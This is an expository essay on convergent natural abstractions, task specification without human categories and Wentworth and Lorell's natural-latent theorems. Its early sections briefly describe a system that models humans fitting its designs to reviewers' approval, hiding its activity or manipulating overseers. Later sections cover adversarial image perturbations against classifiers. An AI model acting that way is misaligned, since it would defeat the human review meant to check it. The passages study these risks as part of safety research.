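# Convergent natural abstractions as a vocabulary for stating tasks without human-specific categories

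## The question: can a useful task be stated without human categories?

A convergent natural abstraction is a way of summarising part of the world that many different capable learners would arrive at, whatever their makeup or goals. An abstraction keeps some information about a system and discards the rest. Temperature, for example, summarises the motions of a vast number of molecules in one number. Convergent abstractions matter to AI safety partly because some designs for safer AI withhold information about people from the system. The system still needs a task specification, a statement of what counts as having done the task, and the words in that specification may depend on human purposes, which are part of what the design withholds. If some categories are not peculiar to humans, perhaps a specification can use those alone.

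### Why anyone would want a system that does not model people

Many proposals for getting AI systems to do what people want rely on a human model, which is a system's internal representation of human thought, preferences or behaviour. Human values are hard to write down, so designers have the system learn them from ratings, approval or observed behaviour. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged safety researchers to put more effort into approaches that do without human models.

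Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that human review of an AI system's work is better evidence of quality when the system has no model of humans. Suppose a system designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its owners first test it on invented city data, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting metrics and arguments. If the system knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to a human reviewer is decent evidence of a good design, because the system could not have aimed for the reviewer's approval. If it has learned what people approve of, its designs are partly fitted to that approval, and the review is no longer an independent test. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies only past exam papers. The student may score well, but the score is weaker evidence of how well they know the subject. Kumar and Garrabrant concede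 that avoiding human models does not remove the problem, because people who reject odd designs and rework the system until its designs look right are also selecting for designs that fool them. But this selection happens only once per round of debugging, and they expect it to be much weaker than selection within the optimisation itself.

They also worry that the first very powerful system may differ from its intended design because of ordinary programming errors, which seem more dangerous in a system that contains a lot of information about human preferences. Their example is a flipped sign that makes a system minimise what it should maximise. This would be a nuisance if the quantity were puzzles solved, but far worse if it were human welfare. A good model of human psychology would also help a misbehaving system hide its activity or manipulate its overseers.

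Evan Hubinger's 2020 "STEM AI" proposal applies this caution by training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and using transparency tools, which inspect the inside of a trained model, to confirm that it considers nothing else. Such a model is a domain-restricted system, meant to know a subject such as chemistry and not to model people. Hubinger thought it could be very valuable for work like protein folding, but could not help align later AI systems, because that requires thinking about humans.

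The main objection to keeping a system ignorant of people is that it makes the system less useful. People want very few of the things a powerful system could do, and picking those out takes information about what people want. A system without that information will either do less or do something nobody asked for. Strict ignorance also makes oversight harder, because people who correct how a system reasons, and not just its answers, put a good deal of information about themselves into it. Ignorance is also not the only route to safety. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, proposes a "Scientist AI" that models people but has no agency of its own. It predicts other agents' planning and deception without choosing predictions for their effect on the world.

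### From a transit system to a formula

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that anyone who gives up human models has to turn useful tasks into "well-specified, human-independent tasks", and that either humans or systems that do not model humans must do this. Their transit example is a hard test because a transit network is for people to use, and they doubt that anyone could specify the problem without modelling people at all.

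It is worth trying anyway. Replace the city with a set of points. For each pair of points i and j, let w_ij be the number of trips per day between them. A network G is a set of links, and d_ij(G) is the shortest travel time from i to j along those links. The task becomes:

minimise Σ w_ij · d_ij(G), subject to total length of G ≤ L

The formula contains no passengers, stations or fares, and solving it takes only graph theory and arithmetic. The human content is in the choices behind the formula. The weights record where people want to go. Adding up travel times treats an hour lost by one traveller as equal to a minute lost by each of sixty, which many people would dispute. The formula also allows a line to run through a cemetery, or a station to sit at the top of forty steps with no lift. A designer can add a term for each of these problems, but only after thinking of it. The formula is a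 proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want.

So the translation is possible, in a sense, but people did the hard part before the system started. For transit, that part is probably most of the problem, while a task like factorising a large number needs almost no translation.

Ordinary technical language has the same problem even when it doesn't mention people. The LessWrong reference entry *value laden* defines a category as value-laden if an agent could not reliably determine it without a lot of complicated information about human goals. Suppose the task is to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5% rise in a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone probably isn't important, but a 5% rise in serotonin that changes the patient's emotional state probably is. Both are small changes in body chemistry, and only human concerns make one more important than the other.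 "Poison" is a similar category. A system could learn from biological data exactly what every substance does to a body and still be unable to determine whether vodka is a poison, which people themselves disagree about.

The entry describes the difficulty in terms of message length. Even if a system has a rich vocabulary for describing biology as it is, defining "important side effect" in that vocabulary might take a very long message, because the boundary depends on everything people happen to care about. People miss this because they apply their own values automatically, so the term feels simple. The entry suggests looking for a broader category with a simpler boundary. "Any side effect" includes all the important ones along with many that nobody minds, and may be far easier to define.

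### Three ways for a term to depend on people

"Human category" covers several things that a designer would handle differently.

"Weed" is an interest-relative term because whether it applies depends on what someone wants or cares about. The U.S. Plant Protection Act defines a "noxious weed" as a plant or plant product that can damage crops, livestock, "other interests of agriculture", irrigation, navigation, public health or the environment. A botanist who knew everything about a plant's genome and growth could not apply that definition without also knowing what people nearby were trying to grow. Knowing the plant's biology would nearly be enough to apply the Act's definition of "plant", which is based on the capacity to propagate and includes pollen, bulbs and tissue cultures.

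"Binds human haemoglobin" is a human-referring term, but it refers to the protein that carries oxygen in human blood only as a physical thing. Chemistry determines whether a molecule binds to that protein, regardless of what anyone wants. A designer could even avoid the word "human" by supplying the protein's amino-acid sequence instead.

"Legal" is a convention-dependent term, because a human rule or agreement determines what it applies to. "One metre" also depends on convention, but it can be restated in physical terms. *SI unit*, a reference text from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), defines the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, and defines the second by a frequency of the caesium atom. A system that knows physics can work out the length without knowing that a standards body exists. "Legal" is harder to restate this way.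 A designer can copy today's limit on some pollutant into a specification as a number, but the number will be out of date once the legislature changes the limit. A term can also depend on both convention and people's interests. For example, "noxious weed", as a statutory term, rests on a convention that Congress adopted, and that convention refers to people's interests.

The philosopher John Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, draws a related and better-known distinction between observer-independent features of the world, such as mass, the chemical bond and photosynthesis, and observer-relative ones, such as money and citizenship. As a rough test, he asks whether the fact could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. By this test, weeds and laws are both observer-relative, although a designer can look up a law but can't look up in the same way the interests that make a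 plant a weed. The test also wrongly makes human haemoglobin observer-relative, because there would be no human blood without conscious humans, even though nobody's attitude makes the molecule what it is. Searle warns that the test is not sufficient.

Searle's claim that all functions are observer-relative is more awkward for technical work. He argues that people say the heart's function is to pump blood because they value survival. If they valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, the heart's function would be to thump. *Screwdriver Philosophy*, an essay on his account of technical functions, quotes his example of a screwdriver, whose mass is intrinsic to it but whose being a screwdriver is not. If Searle is right, interest-relative terms such as "filter", "defect" and "waste product" appear throughout engineering and biology. He admits that many people disagree. A designer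 can often avoid the dispute by specifying the effect (this part moves fluid from here to there) without saying what the part is for.

### The reply from convergence

The reply is an argument with three premises. First, capable learners that model the same domain come to use some of the same categories, even if they are built differently and have different aims. The usual candidates are object, temperature and structure. Second, a category that any capable learner would come to use in modelling a domain is not specifically human, even though humans use it too. Third, some worthwhile tasks can be specified using only such categories. Therefore designers can state some worthwhile tasks without specifically human categories, and could in principle give them to a system that has no model of humans.

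The premise about shared categories, a broad form of which is called the natural abstraction hypothesis, is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) think the evidence already favours the premise, because babies learn new words from a handful of examples and separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

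The second premise needs qualifying, because any capable modeller of life on Earth would come to use the category "human". Convergence shows that a category does not depend on human makeup or wants, but not that it has nothing to do with humans. A designer who wants a system ignorant of people needs both. The choice of domain therefore always matters, since a learner of zoology has reason to form the category "human" and a learner confined to inorganic chemistry does not.

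As for the third, "worthwhile" plainly depends on someone's interests. This is less of a problem than it looks, because the word describes the designers' reason for choosing the task and need not appear in the specification. A person can want a stronger alloy for entirely human reasons and still ask for it in terms of tensile strength and density. The harder problem is that the conclusion covers only "some" tasks. A single good example would satisfy it, but a vocabulary that worked only for a few puzzles would be a weak safety plan.

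### The statement and the solver

A system can have models of humans even when its task is specified without human categories. The transit formula above mentions no people, but a language model trained on billions of pages of human writing could be used to solve it, and that model would contain a great deal of information about commuters, planners and the person reading its answer. Whether a system models humans depends largely on its training. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly observe that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

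The mismatch can also occur in the other direction. A system trained only on chemical data might be asked for a "useful" catalyst. Nothing in its data corresponds to that word, so someone must either replace it with a measurable property or teach the system about users.

A clean statement is thus necessary for a domain-restricted system, but far from sufficient. It has some value even when the solver knows about people. If a program can check the answer against the formula, the result doesn't depend on anyone's approval, so the solver gains nothing by presenting its answer persuasively. But the check covers only the part of the goal that the formula captures. Someone still has to judge whether a city should build a network with an excellent score, and a solver that models people could influence that judgement.

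### Coins, entropy and latent variables

The mathematical work on convergence uses a few ideas from probability, which two coins can illustrate. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin B with probability 0.1. Someone picks one of the coins with equal probability and tosses it repeatedly.

Entropy measures average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. For outcomes with probabilities p it is:

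H = −Σ p · log₂ p

An observer who does not know which coin is being tossed gives the first toss a 0.5 chance of heads, so its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If the observer knows it is coin A, the entropy is 0.47 bits. For a coin with two heads, it is zero.

Two outcomes are independent when learning one does not change the probability of the other. Tosses of a known coin are independent, but tosses of the unknown coin are not, because a head on the first toss raises the probability that the coin is A from 0.5 to 0.9. This raises the probability of a second head to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Queen Mary University of London's *Independence and conditional independence* makes the same point with two people, Norman and Martin, who toss the same possibly biased coin. Martin's result is evidence about Norman's, though neither toss affects the other.

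Once the observer knows which coin it is, the connection disappears. Given coin A, the second toss has a 0.9 chance of heads whatever happened on the first. This is conditional independence. With X₁ and X₂ for the two tosses and Λ for the identity of the coin:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

For the observer who does not know the coin, seeing the first toss cuts the entropy of the second from 1 bit to about 0.68. The difference, 0.32 bits, is the mutual information between the tosses, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Kumar and Garrabrant use the same measure to state their worry about audits, which is that human models raise the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement meant to check them.

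The coin's identity is a latent variable, a quantity in a model that explains the observations but is not observed directly. Observers can still infer it. After three heads in a row, the probability of coin A is 0.9986, which leaves about 0.015 bits of uncertainty.

However, the tosses do not determine which latent variable an observer uses. One observer might track only the coin, while another tracks the coin and the year it was minted. If the year does not affect how the coin lands, both predict every toss equally well. Wentworth and Lorell connect this to a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, which is that two models can agree on every testable prediction but have radically different internal structures. Successful prediction alone therefore does not guarantee shared categories, and the argument from convergence needs another reason to expect them.

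## What it means for an abstraction to be convergent

One reason to expect different learners to share categories is that there may be only a few good ways to summarize the world. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) named this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis and split it into three claims: abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility.

Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, whatever matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. A gear consists of an enormous number of jostling atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Write X for the full state of the gear, Y for the state of some distant part of the gearbox and S for the angle. Then:

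P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | S)

Suppose S summarizes what one part of a system, X, reveals about another part, Y. Someone who knows S learns almost nothing more about Y from the position of every atom in X, because noise between the two parts wipes out the rest of the information. Wentworth and Lorell later turned this into an exact condition in their work on natural latents. Wentworth thinks all of science relies on something like this condition. For example, countless things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a slope, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time.

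Convergence is the claim that many kinds of learner find and use approximately the same summaries. A further claim, called human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others were true. For example, every well-trained machine might find the same compact summary of a system, even though no human has named it. Wentworth therefore proposed testing the claims separately. Researchers could simulate a realistic system in detail, measure how much information survives at a distance, and check whether what survives looks familiar to people. To test convergence, they could train learners in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the learners. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, he also distinguished the structure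 of the world from the internal organisation of a learner. If the two were the same by definition, the claim that one reflects the other would be trivial.

Wentworth hoped that most human concepts would turn out to be natural, because he wanted machines to learn the things people care about. A task specification needs only the concepts it uses to be convergent, so a designer who wants a stronger alloy doesn't need "friendship" to be. But "approximately the same" may be too loose for a specification, since a system that optimizes hard for a target will exploit any difference between its category and the designer's.

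### Why learners might find the same summaries

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had given an explanation for convergence decades earlier in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), where he asked whether people could talk to beings from another planet. He thought they could if the aliens were willing, because every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, and needs ideas such as "thing" and "goal" to manage them. He also proposed a "sparseness principle", which is that some useful ideas have no close alternatives that are nearly as simple. Any search that starts with simple ideas will therefore reach those first.

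His evidence came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They ran through the simplest Turing machines, which are idealised computers that each follow a short table of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most fell into endless loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. A machine that counted in a different way would have to be far more complicated, so a mind that builds up from simple processes should find ordinary counting long before any alternative.

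Arithmetic is also very hard to alter. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would equal 0, so 4 + 5 would equal 3, and a sum could be smaller than either of the numbers added. Mathematicians have uses for such systems, but nobody could use one to keep count of objects.

Sparseness favors the coin observer who ignores the year of minting over the one who tracks it. Tracking it takes memory and improves no prediction, so a learner that has to save memory will drop it. Minsky makes the same point about the word "green". Two people could in principle mean different things by it and never notice, but one meaning would almost certainly be much more complicated than the other, and both people would build the simpler one first.

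Minsky calls his arguments "very weak", and arithmetic is the only case he works through. He suspects that ideas about objects, causes and goals are similarly isolated, but he also expects sparseness to fail at some point, because complicated things have many variants. He warns that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple, since standing on two feet feels easy but requires very complex machinery in the brain. He makes a strong case that aliens would share our concept of number, but gives little reason to think they would share a concept like "chair".

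### Does the agreement come from the world or from the learners?

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities between the learners. Its main example is a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. The player moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half.

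A program of unlimited length can play perfectly with a separate rule for each square and colour, which makes 72 rules. A program under pressure to be short can manage with four, by sorting the squares into "top half" and "bottom half". If the scoring changes so that points come from white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner 4-by-4 square, a short program would sort the squares into "rim" and "middle" instead. The two short programs have the same world, the same view of it and the same limits on length, so their categories differ because of the scoring.

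The essay's author makes similar points about learners' senses, surroundings and constraints. For instance, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the category "blue". The author argues that once a defender of the hypothesis requires learners to be similar in all these ways and in their goals, the hypothesis is close to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike.

A defender replied in the comments that most of these requirements are unnecessary. Learners have to share an environment but don't need the same senses, although learners with different senses need more ability before they agree. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but came to use both categories as their capabilities grew. Learners don't need the same goals either, though the defender accepts that if learners with different goals failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis. But their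 goals and training must reward fairly general competence, and a narrower learner will use only some of the natural abstractions. A learner could do without them, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this could take exponentially more computation or data. Nearly all highly capable systems should therefore use natural abstractions, because reasoning both efficiently and correctly relies on them.

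The pixel game is a weak counterexample to this version of the hypothesis. If each pixel's starting colour is random and independent of the others, no part of the grid carries information about any other part. A learner then has no summary to discover, and only the scoring rule can make one group of pixels matter. Most real environments have much more structure. If black shapes drifted around the grid as rigid blocks, players with very different scoring rules would have reason to keep track of the blocks.

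But even in the defender's version, the hypothesis doesn't determine which natural abstractions a deliberately domain-restricted system will have. This matters for task specifications because the system's designer would have to check which ones it has.

Another commenter imagined both players on the same board. Each then has to predict the other's moves, so the player who cares about the top half also has reason to learn "rim" and "middle". This supports convergence, but by the same reasoning, a system that has to predict people has reason to learn even their interest-relative categories.

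### Agreement that breaks under optimisation

The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a weaker claim than Wentworth's. It argues that learners arrive at the same abstraction when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings, and that the agreement may disappear if the architecture, the training or the strength of optimisation changes. The essay bases this on an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both need to move quickly and efficiently through water. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like them, partly because squid have no backbone. On this view, a shared abstraction could reflect the structure of the world or something the learners have in common, and observing that similar systems agree can't show which.

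The main example is image classification. A standard classifier and a person agree about ordinary photographs of apples. But by searching for the right tiny change to the pixels, someone can produce a picture that a person sees as an apple and the classifier confidently labels "toaster". The classifier's category matches the human one on natural images but differs from it on some altered images.

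The author contrasts this with the classifier in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and colleagues, 2024), which takes in several copies of each image at different resolutions. The attacks that still worked on it tended to change images in ways that people could understand. For example, one attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white of the cloud as snow. The author concludes that human-like categories such as "mountain" are convergent for systems trained on internet images, but only if the architecture requires some consistency across scales.

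Later tests make this contrast less impressive. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang and colleagues attacked the classifier with methods adapted to its design. Its accuracy under attack fell from 48% to 14% in one test and from 62% to 11% in another. They had originally reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) traced that figure to image changes up to 20 times larger than the standard limit of 8 steps out of 255 for each colour value. The note also reports that attacks within the limit that fool a strong version of the classifier frequently mislead people too. Using several resolutions probably brings the machine's categories closer to human ones, but the classifier still mislabels most images under attack.

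Fragile agreement is a particular problem for task specifications because giving a system a target is a form of optimisation pressure, so the agreement can fail even without an attacker. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that optimising an image to be as apple-like as possible also makes the classifier's category diverge from the human one. A classifier that sorts fruit on a conveyor belt may never encounter such an image, but a system told to produce whatever scores highest as "apple" will search for one.

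One commenter doubted that the weaker hypothesis differs much from the original, arguing that nearly all learners face the pressures that matter, which are to predict well and to use little time and memory. If learners had to share more than these pressures to agree, the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting. Another comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a similar point about wings, which evolved repeatedly only because physical laws determine what can fly.

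These comments are right that an abstraction that needs only pressure to predict and limited resources would be the most dependable kind. But the apple classifier was under both pressures and still drew its boundary differently from people, because its training rewarded correct labels on ordinary photographs and did not penalize errors on strange ones. Even if every learner is under pressure to predict, what they have to predict can differ.

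### Useful abstractions and indispensable ones

A convergent abstraction may be useful to many learners without being necessary for any particular task. In the pixel game, a perfect player must treat the top squares differently from the bottom ones, but the program with 72 rules does this without containing anything that corresponds to "top half". The category is useful only to programs that have to be short.

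A designer can test whether a system has an abstraction by choosing a task that is impossible without it, since good performance then shows that the system has the abstraction in some form. If the abstraction is only useful for the task, a system may perform well without it, because a learner that has found one adequate method gains little by looking for another. Very general abstractions such as "separate object" are more likely to be indispensable than detailed ones such as "apple".

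*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* proposes that an abstraction is more natural the better it fits the combined built-in tendencies of algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently. This seems more realistic than a yes-or-no definition, since even usefulness comes in degrees, but it leaves a designer to decide how natural an abstraction needs to be.

### What the learners have to share

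*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* lists several things that learners may have in common: physics, scale, senses, and an environment of human culture and language. Learners that share only physics should agree on a few very general ideas, and each further thing they share should add more. The table roughly orders six words by how much learners would need to share to agree on them, mostly following the paper's predictions about aliens who land on Earth.

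| Word | What learners need to share | A learner that might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Limited resources and separate things to count | One that only ever meets smooth, continuous flows |
| Solid object | Physics and roughly human scale | One that models single molecules |
| Liquid | Physics and roughly human scale | One that models only interstellar gas |
| Container | The above, plus a need to keep things in place | One that models only the open ocean |
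| Apple | Life on Earth, or pictures of it | One confined to inorganic chemistry |
| Money | Human practices | One that studies only plants |

Physics alone may be enough for the loose idea of an object, a bounded thing that persists. The same author estimates that an atom-by-atom description of an apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, while its position, its momentum and a few other numbers are often all that anyone needs. The concept "solid" depends more on scale. The bacterium E. coli obeys the same physics as people, but as Wentworth described it on AXRP, it finds sugar by tracking whether the concentration rises or falls as it swims. E. coli is hardly a capable learner, but a capable learner of that size might well find concentrations more important than solid things.

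Unlike colour words, which depend on sight, none of the six words depends on a single sense. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) predicts that AI models' internal representations will grow more alike as the models scale up, but Huh and colleagues accept in it that touch could convey the shapes of objects but not their colours. Instruments can fill such gaps, as they did for infrared. A learner's senses therefore probably affect which abstractions it finds first more than which ones it could ever find.

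"Container" can mean a hollow shape that keeps a liquid from flowing away, which is a matter of geometry and gravity. It can also mean a thing for holding liquids, which is a function, and Searle would call it observer-relative. A designer who needs the word should specify the shape, not the function.

It is hard to tell whether "apple" is a convergent abstraction because much of the evidence comes from photographs. Neural networks can learn to recognise apples from raw photographs, but people chose what to photograph. *An Ontology of Representations*, a 2026 critique of several convergence hypotheses, extends this worry to all training data. Even a collection of every existing dataset would reflect human instruments and choices. A learner with access to plant genomes could perhaps learn the concept from those instead.

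Coins, banknotes and bank records share no physical property that sets them apart from everything else, but any capable learner of human economies would still need the category "money". Like "human", "money" is therefore convergent within its domain but does not help keep a system ignorant of people.

The ladder isn't a strict order. A bat lives at roughly human scale but relies on a different main sense, and a language model trained only on text has a great deal of human language but no senses. A designer therefore has to state which conditions hold for a particular system, rather than just name a rung.

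A word is safe in a task specification only for a stated class of learners, and only if every capable learner in that class applies it to the same cases as the designer does, including the odd cases that a hard search for a high score would turn up. "Liquid" may pass this test for systems trained on simulations of water in pipes. It may fail for a system that models a few dozen molecules at a time, because a cluster that small has no sharp boundary between solid and liquid.

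A larger class of problem-solvers makes it more plausible that a word they all share doesn't depend on human makeup, but it also leaves fewer shared words. If the class includes every possible problem-solver, they may share only number and a few other very general ideas. Language models trained on human writing share almost the whole dictionary, including "weed" and "waste", but a designer who wants to avoid human models has already ruled these systems out.

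## A mathematical condition for translating a concept between minds

Physics, scale and senses are only a rough guide to which concepts two learners will share. Wentworth and Lorell looked for an exact condition under which an agent can be sure that a concept in its own model is recoverable from another agent's model, even if it knows almost nothing about how the other agent thinks. Quine's problem was that identical predictions alone don't guarantee this.

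### Two agents with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell call the two agents Alice and Bob. Each has a probabilistic model of the same environment, and both models give the same probabilities for two observables, X₁ and X₂. These might be two regions of space, two moments in time or two batches of data. Alice explains the observables with a latent variable Λᴬ, which might be a single number, and Bob explains them with Λᴮ, which might be thousands of interrelated numbers.

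Alice wants a guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers. In a task specification, Alice is the designer and Bob is the machine. If the guarantee holds, the machine's model already contains the information needed to apply the designer's word.

The guarantee depends on two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the latent accounts for everything the two observables have in common. Given the latent, they are conditionally independent, as the coin tosses were once the observer knew which coin it was. Wentworth and Lorell require mediation of both agents' latents, since a good model should explain why its observables are related. Real latents rarely satisfy it exactly, so the approximate version allows a small amount of leftover mutual information, ε:

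I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε

The other condition is redundancy, which means that either observable is enough to determine the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For example, if the observables are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant insofar as any one patch reveals it. The approximate version allows a little uncertainty to remain after seeing one observable:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

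A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas, with well-separated chunks of the gas as the observables.

Whether a latent is natural depends on the observables. When X₁ and X₂ are single tosses of one of the two coins, which land heads with probability 0.9 and 0.1, the coin's identity satisfies mediation exactly but fails redundancy badly, because one toss leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. When X₁ and X₂ are batches of ten tosses, either batch leaves only about 0.003 bits, so the identity is very nearly a natural latent.

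### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between the observables X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

To see why, suppose that someone knows Λ but is still unsure about Λ′. Because Λ′ is redundant, X₁ and X₂ each determine it. Seeing X₁ would therefore settle Λ′, which would reveal something about X₂. This contradicts mediation, which requires that X₁ carry no information about X₂ once Λ is known. So Λ must determine Λ′.

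The argument survives approximation. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a comment on the paper, proves the theorem again using entropy alone. In the notation used here, the result is:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ. Seeing X₁ as well would reduce this uncertainty to at most H(Λ′ | X₁). The reduction equals the information that X₁ shares with Λ′ given Λ. This is at most the information that X₁ shares with X₂ given Λ, plus H(Λ′ | X₂), which is small when X₂ nearly determines Λ′. If all three errors on the right are small, the left side is small too.

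A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains at least its information. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, so they contain the same information in different forms, like a distance given in miles and in kilometres.

### The translation theorem

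Alice gets her guarantee if Λᴬ is a natural latent. Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption and hers is redundant, so his determines hers. This holds for every latent Bob might use, whatever his senses, goals or internal design.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. This is allowed because X₁ is trivially a mediator, since someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, it must then be a function of X₁. But Bob could equally well have used X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. Her latent is therefore redundant, and because it was already a mediator, it is a natural latent.

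This half of the theorem depends entirely on an unusual case, in which Bob explains the world by memorising a piece of it. If Alice knew that Bob's memory was too small for this, she might be able to translate concepts that are not natural latents. So a word that fails the condition may still translate to the machines a designer actually has.

The half that a designer needs also requires less of her than it seems to. Bob's latent must mediate between the two observables and Alice's must be redundant, but Alice's doesn't have to mediate. Any redundant variable can be read from the machine's latent. Mediation would also ensure that her word leaves out nothing the two observables share, which matters for a scientific theory but may not matter for a task.

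### Two thousand flips of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the central theorem with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and finds the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

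The bias mediates exactly, since the flips are independent once Carol knows it. The median is only approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it with certainty but the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. The two medians differ a little under 2% of the time.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol is in real doubt only about coins within 0.03 of one half. Those are about 6% of the possible coins and contribute roughly 1 bit each, which gives 0.06 bits.

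In Wentworth and Lorell's general bound, the mediation error is added to twice the redundancy error:

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

So the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The bound is loose because it applies the larger redundancy error to both batches, though the first batch has none. Keeping the two errors separate, as in the entropy inequality above, gives a bound of 0.058 bits, and the true value is about 0.04 bits.

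The best candidate for a natural latent is a rounded bias. The median doesn't qualify because it accounts for less than 1 of the nearly 4 bits of information the two batches share. The exact bias doesn't qualify because a finite batch can't determine all its decimal places. Coarser rounding makes the latent easier to recover from one batch but leaves more of the shared information unexplained.

### When natural latents exist

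If Λ is exactly redundant, then f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂). Mediation then requires the observables to be independent given f₁(X₁). An exact natural latent exists only when the observables meet both conditions. A commenter on *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* by Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) gives the example of two strings of random bits that have the same first half and unrelated second halves. The shared half is a natural latent because either string reveals it and the strings have nothing else in common.

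Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate, so we need to know how much error is too much. Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two trivial latents are always available. One is a constant, which can be recovered from either observable but explains none of the dependence between them, so its error is the mutual information I(X₁; X₂). The other is a copy of one observable, which explains all of the dependence but is hard to recover from the other observable. Its error is H(X₂ | X₁) or H(X₁ | X₂), depending on which observable it copies. A natural latent is interesting only if its errors are well below those of both trivial latents.

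Many distributions have no such latent. For single tosses of the two coins, the constant has an error of 0.32 bits and a copy has an error of 0.68 bits, and no latent that is a function of the tosses has a smaller error than the constant. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically through a family of paired variables that ranged from perfectly correlated to independent. Across the whole range, the best latent of this kind scored about the same as the better of the two trivial latents, the constant and the copy. Moderate correlation, which is common in real data, seems to be the worst case for this theory.

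A looser version of redundancy requires only that X₂ add nothing about the latent once X₁ is known, even if X₁ doesn't determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "stochastic" if it satisfies mediation and this looser version, and "deterministic" if it satisfies mediation and the strict version. A commenter on their 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* imagines a mirror that may fog and skin that may get goosebumps, depending on the temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but still doesn't know the temperature.

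In that post, Wentworth and Lorell argued that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors at most about nine times as large. For the mirror and the skin, the deterministic latent would record only whether the temperature is in the range where both react, assuming that they react in nearly the same range. This would be useful to designers because it turns a vague shared concept into a crisp but coarser one. But Harwood and Gillen found that one step of the proof could introduce unlimited error. The translation theorem was unaffected, since it uses the strict version throughout.

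A year later, *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) presented a new proof, written with the help of language models and checked by computer in the proof language Lean. It shows that the total error of the deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. Improvements reported in the comments reduced this factor to 698 and then to 96, and another result showed that it can't be lower than about 1.948. A related proof covers any number of observables.

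For now, the guarantee is too weak to use. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 guarantees only that a deterministic one exists with an error below 0.96 bits, and a fair coin toss has just 1 bit of uncertainty. Lorell expects the true factor to be between about 2 and 5, which would make the result practical.

### Who chooses the observables?

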